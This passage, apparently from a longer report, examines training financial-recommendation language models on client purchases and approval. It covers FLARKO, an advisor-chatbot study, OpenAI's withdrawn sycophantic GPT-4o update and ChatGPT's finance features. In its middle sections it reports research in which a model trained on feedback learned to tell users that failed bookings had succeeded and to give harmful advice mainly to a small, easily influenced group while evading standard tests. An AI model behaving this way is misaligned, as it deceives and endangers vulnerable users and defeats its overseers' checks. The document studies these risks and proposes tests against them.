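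The 230 decisions came from only ten participants, so they provide much less evidence than 230 independent decisions would. For example, a participant who bought Tesla every day would contribute 23 nearly identical choices.

### A label that requires both purchase and profit

A model that imitates clients repeats their mistakes, and one that optimises only for profit may recommend assets that clients ignore. In *Aligning Language Models with Investor and Market Behavior for Financial Recommendations*, Spadea and Seneviratne (2025) try to avoid both problems with a system called FLARKO, which they trained on FAR-Trans, the records of real clients at a European bank.

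FLARKO gives a language model the client's past trades and a summary of each asset's prices, then asks for three recommendations for the next 180 days. For training, Spadea and Seneviratne label an asset desirable if the client bought it within those 180 days and its price rose over the same period, and undesirable otherwise. For each client and date, they write one answer listing desirable assets and another listing undesirable ones.

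They then tune the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. Many methods for tuning language models need pairs of answers to the same question, with a note of which is better. KTO needs only a yes or no for each answer, and it increases the average of

v = σ(β · (k − z)) for a desirable answer

v = σ(β · (z − k)) for an undesirable answer

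Here k is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since tuning began, and z measures how far, on average, the model has moved from its starting point. σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly the curve levels off. If β is 1 and z is 0, doubling the probability of a desirable answer raises v from 0.50 to 0.67, and doubling it again raises v only to 0.80. The shape comes from the work of the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who found that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and respond less to each further gain.

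The label works like a reward, but FLARKO learns from a fixed set of records and never tries a recommendation on a client. It is therefore simpler than full reinforcement learning, and it does not plan ahead.

The test dates run from December 2021 to June 2022, after the end of the training data. The table shows how often recommendations from four sizes of the Qwen3 model (in billions of parameters) included an asset that the client bought and that gained value.

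| Model size | Trades and prices | Client's trades only | Prices only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5% | 25.5% | 23.2% | 22.4% |
| 1.7 | 5.2% | 26.4% | 34.5% | 37.2% |
| 4 | 16.4% | 29.7% | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| 8 | 6.8% | 35.9% | 24.4% | 21.6% |

The best result came from a model that received no information about the client or the market, so it could only suggest assets that had done well in training. Spadea and Seneviratne report that FLARKO easily beats the standard recommenders, including a list of popular assets, on this measure, but personalisation can't explain the lead of its best version. They also conclude that combining trades and prices works best, but in this table the combination never ranks first and ranks last for three of the four models. They suggest that the smaller models struggle with such long inputs.

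Different versions also appear to have been tested on different numbers of cases. The reported percentages and standard errors imply 29 successes in 78 cases for the best result, and 50 in 196 for the smallest model with the client's trades. If the researchers left out cases where a model gave no usable answer, the smallest model was helpful more often than the version with the best result.

### What the joint label leaves out

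The joint label removes one bad incentive, because a purchase that loses money no longer earns a reward. But, like the profit-weighted score in the section on the bank's records, it still rewards popular assets more than good ones. Suppose 10 per cent of clients buy fund A, which gains value in 55 per cent of half-years, and 1 per cent buy fund B, which gains value in 90 per cent. If clients' timing is no better than chance, A receives the desirable label for 5.5 per cent of clients and B for 0.9 per cent. A model trained on these labels would strongly favour A.

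Fund B may sell badly only because the bank never displayed it, yet it gets the same label as a fund that lost half the client's money. Training on these labels therefore makes the model less likely to introduce clients to suitable investments they don't know, which is much of the value of having an adviser.

The label also ignores the size of gains and losses. The strategy from the section on realised returns, which earns 1 per cent in most months and occasionally loses 60 per cent, would have a 94 per cent chance of a gain over six months. A savings account that paid interest would score only slightly higher. A designer could partly fix the label by requiring each asset to beat an index fund with similar risk.

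Spadea and Seneviratne also tested a version in which 20 simulated institutions train one model together without sharing their clients' records. This protects privacy, and the shared model's best score was only slightly lower, at 34.7 per cent. However, all the institutions would give advice from the same model, which increases the risk of herding described in the section on fund platforms.

### Whether clients can recognise good advice

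An adviser can learn from a client's approval even when the client buys nothing. But approval is a useful reward only if clients approve of good advice more than bad, and an experiment on investment advice gives reason to doubt that they do.

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people at a university and kept the data from 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. A chatbot built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small language model, asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four shares. Participants ranked the shares and rated the chatbot. A financial expert had already ranked the shares by how many of the investor's three preferences each one met. Participants had no money at stake, and the expert's ranking did not measure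 later returns.

One group of participants compared a plain chatbot with one that used the preferences it had collected. Another group compared two personalised chatbots, one with an extroverted manner and the other with a conscientious one.

| Chatbot | Agreement with the expert (−1 to 1) | Willingness to use it (1 to 7) | Overall satisfaction (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.11 | 5.31 | 5.34 |
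| Personalised | 0.31 | 5.48 | 5.69 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 4.89 | 5.27 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.46 | 5.58 |

Participants ranked the shares better after talking to the personalised chatbot, but they rated the two chatbots almost the same. The only significant difference in the ratings was that participants thought the personalised one gave them more of the financial knowledge they needed.

Agreement with the expert rose to 0.48 when the chatbot had identified at least half of the investor's preferences, but fell to −0.23 when it had not. The negative figure means that participants tended to prefer the less suitable shares. Across all versions, the chatbots identified 70 per cent of preferences, compared with 85 per cent for a human expert. For an investor who wanted risky, undervalued companies, they identified only 53 per cent, about the same as guessing. Some participants confused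 financial terms, and the chatbot sometimes recorded preferences they had not expressed.

These errors are a practical risk for designs such as *LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender*, which rewards portfolios for matching the preferences that a language model extracts.

Participants were more willing to use the extroverted chatbot than the conscientious one, although they ranked shares less accurately after talking to it. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people may put more trust in worse advice. The evidence for the preference is fairly strong, since its p-value of 0.005 remains significant after correcting for the seven questions asked. The difference in quality is much less certain, because individual results vary widely with only four shares to rank, and a gap of 0.14 between two groups of about 30 people has a standard error of roughly 0.15. The safer conclusion is that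 people preferred the extroverted chatbot even though its advice was no better.

The chatbots' wording may explain this, since the extroverted one used more positive words and tended to skip over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. A bandit algorithm that chose between the two based on clients' willingness to return would soon give everyone the extroverted one. The clients would have rated it before learning how any of the shares performed.

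### Learning which users to mislead

A system that is continually trained on approval can do more than adopt a cheerful tone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using reinforcement learning on simulated users, though none of the conversations concerned investments.

The researchers used KTO, as FLARKO does, but in repeated rounds. In each round the language model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained the model on this feedback, and the updated model held the next round of conversations. The model, Llama-3-8B, had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most situations.

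Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to get approval. In simulated therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In a booking task, its tool always failed and users disliked hearing about the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, which they could not check during the conversation.

In the first tests, all users rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users easy to influence, while the rest preferred sensible answers. The model learned to recognise the 2 per cent from hints in their descriptions and gave harmful advice mainly to them.

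A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2 per cent of clients want to put all their savings into one share. They approve of encouragement 90 per cent of the time and of a warning 30 per cent. The other clients approve of encouragement 10 per cent of the time and of a warning 70 per cent.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 11.6% |
| Warn everyone | 69.2% |
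| Encourage the 2 per cent and warn the rest | 70.4% |

A model that can't tell the clients apart wins the most approval by warning everyone, but one that can tell them apart wins more by encouraging the people most likely to ruin themselves. Average approval would rise by about one percentage point, which the firm might take as a sign of better service. If a supervisor read 100 randomly chosen conversations, there would be a 13 per cent chance that none involved the clients the model had encouraged.

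The user tampering described in the previous section pays off over many recommendations. Here the model gets the investor's approval within one or two replies, so the incentive does not depend on planning ahead, and setting the discount factor to 0 would not prevent it.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but it persisted in simulated therapy even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the changes in the model's behaviour, particularly when only 2 per cent of users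 were easy to influence.

Language models also played the users, and the researchers' instructions determined what they liked. The experiment shows what a model can learn through training if some real people respond this way, but not how many do. Williams and colleagues think it plausible that a small minority do. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human judgements made models better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right.

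### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then behind it, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The account concerns ChatGPT in general rather than financial advice.

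OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so it is unclear from the company's account how much of the flattery came from the new reward.

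How the problem got past OpenAI's checks is also relevant to financial firms. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when user data look good.

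A broker that trained an assistant on approval and then tested it on approval would repeat the same mistake. It would need at least one measure that clients' opinions can't influence, such as whether the recommended portfolio's risk and fees suit the client's circumstances.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice whose faults soon become obvious. It helps less with investments, because a client who put everything into one share may be delighted after a lucky year, and a client with a sensible portfolio may be unhappy after a market fall.

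### Assistants connected to clients' accounts

OpenAI has since moved further into personal finance. In *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), it announced in May that some American subscribers could connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT and ask questions about their own money. It opened the service to more subscribers in June. IT之家's *Mac版ChatGPT新增“财务”入口* (2026) reports that the service reached the Mac app on 12 November.

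The service can connect to more than 12,000 institutions, including the brokers Schwab, Fidelity and Robinhood. Quartz (2026) reports that ChatGPT can read balances, transactions and investments but cannot move money. A client who follows its advice must therefore place the trade herself. This gives her time to reconsider but doesn't improve the advice.

OpenAI has disclosed that the service uses GPT-5.5 and that finance experts helped to train and test it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT finance tools with bank account integration*. GPT-5.5 is a later model than any in Conv-FinRe. OpenAI deletes account data from ChatGPT within 30 days after a user disconnects, and users can delete the financial "memories" it stores. The company says more than 200 million people a month already ask ChatGPT about money.

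OpenAI started with a small group so that it could "learn from real-world use". The phrase may mean only that staff study complaints and fix faults, so it does not establish that the company trains the model on clients' approval of financial answers. A firm could settle this for clients by stating whether ratings of financial answers enter any reward, and whether the model can use account data when it learns which answers get good ratings.

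Account data could make targeting easier. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment had only a short description of each user, whereas a finance assistant may have access to years of spending, losses and late payments. In its review of the 2025 update, OpenAI said that stored memories sometimes made flattery worse, but that it had no evidence that they did so generally.

A firm could test for targeting before release by writing pairs of imaginary clients with identical finances and goals, one who sounds independent and one who sounds easily led and excited about a particular share. If the assistant recommended putting more money into that share for the second client, the firm would know the assistant was responding to her enthusiasm instead of her circumstances. The firm would need to repeat the test after each round of training, since Williams and colleagues' model gave mostly sensible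 answers at first and changed within a few rounds.
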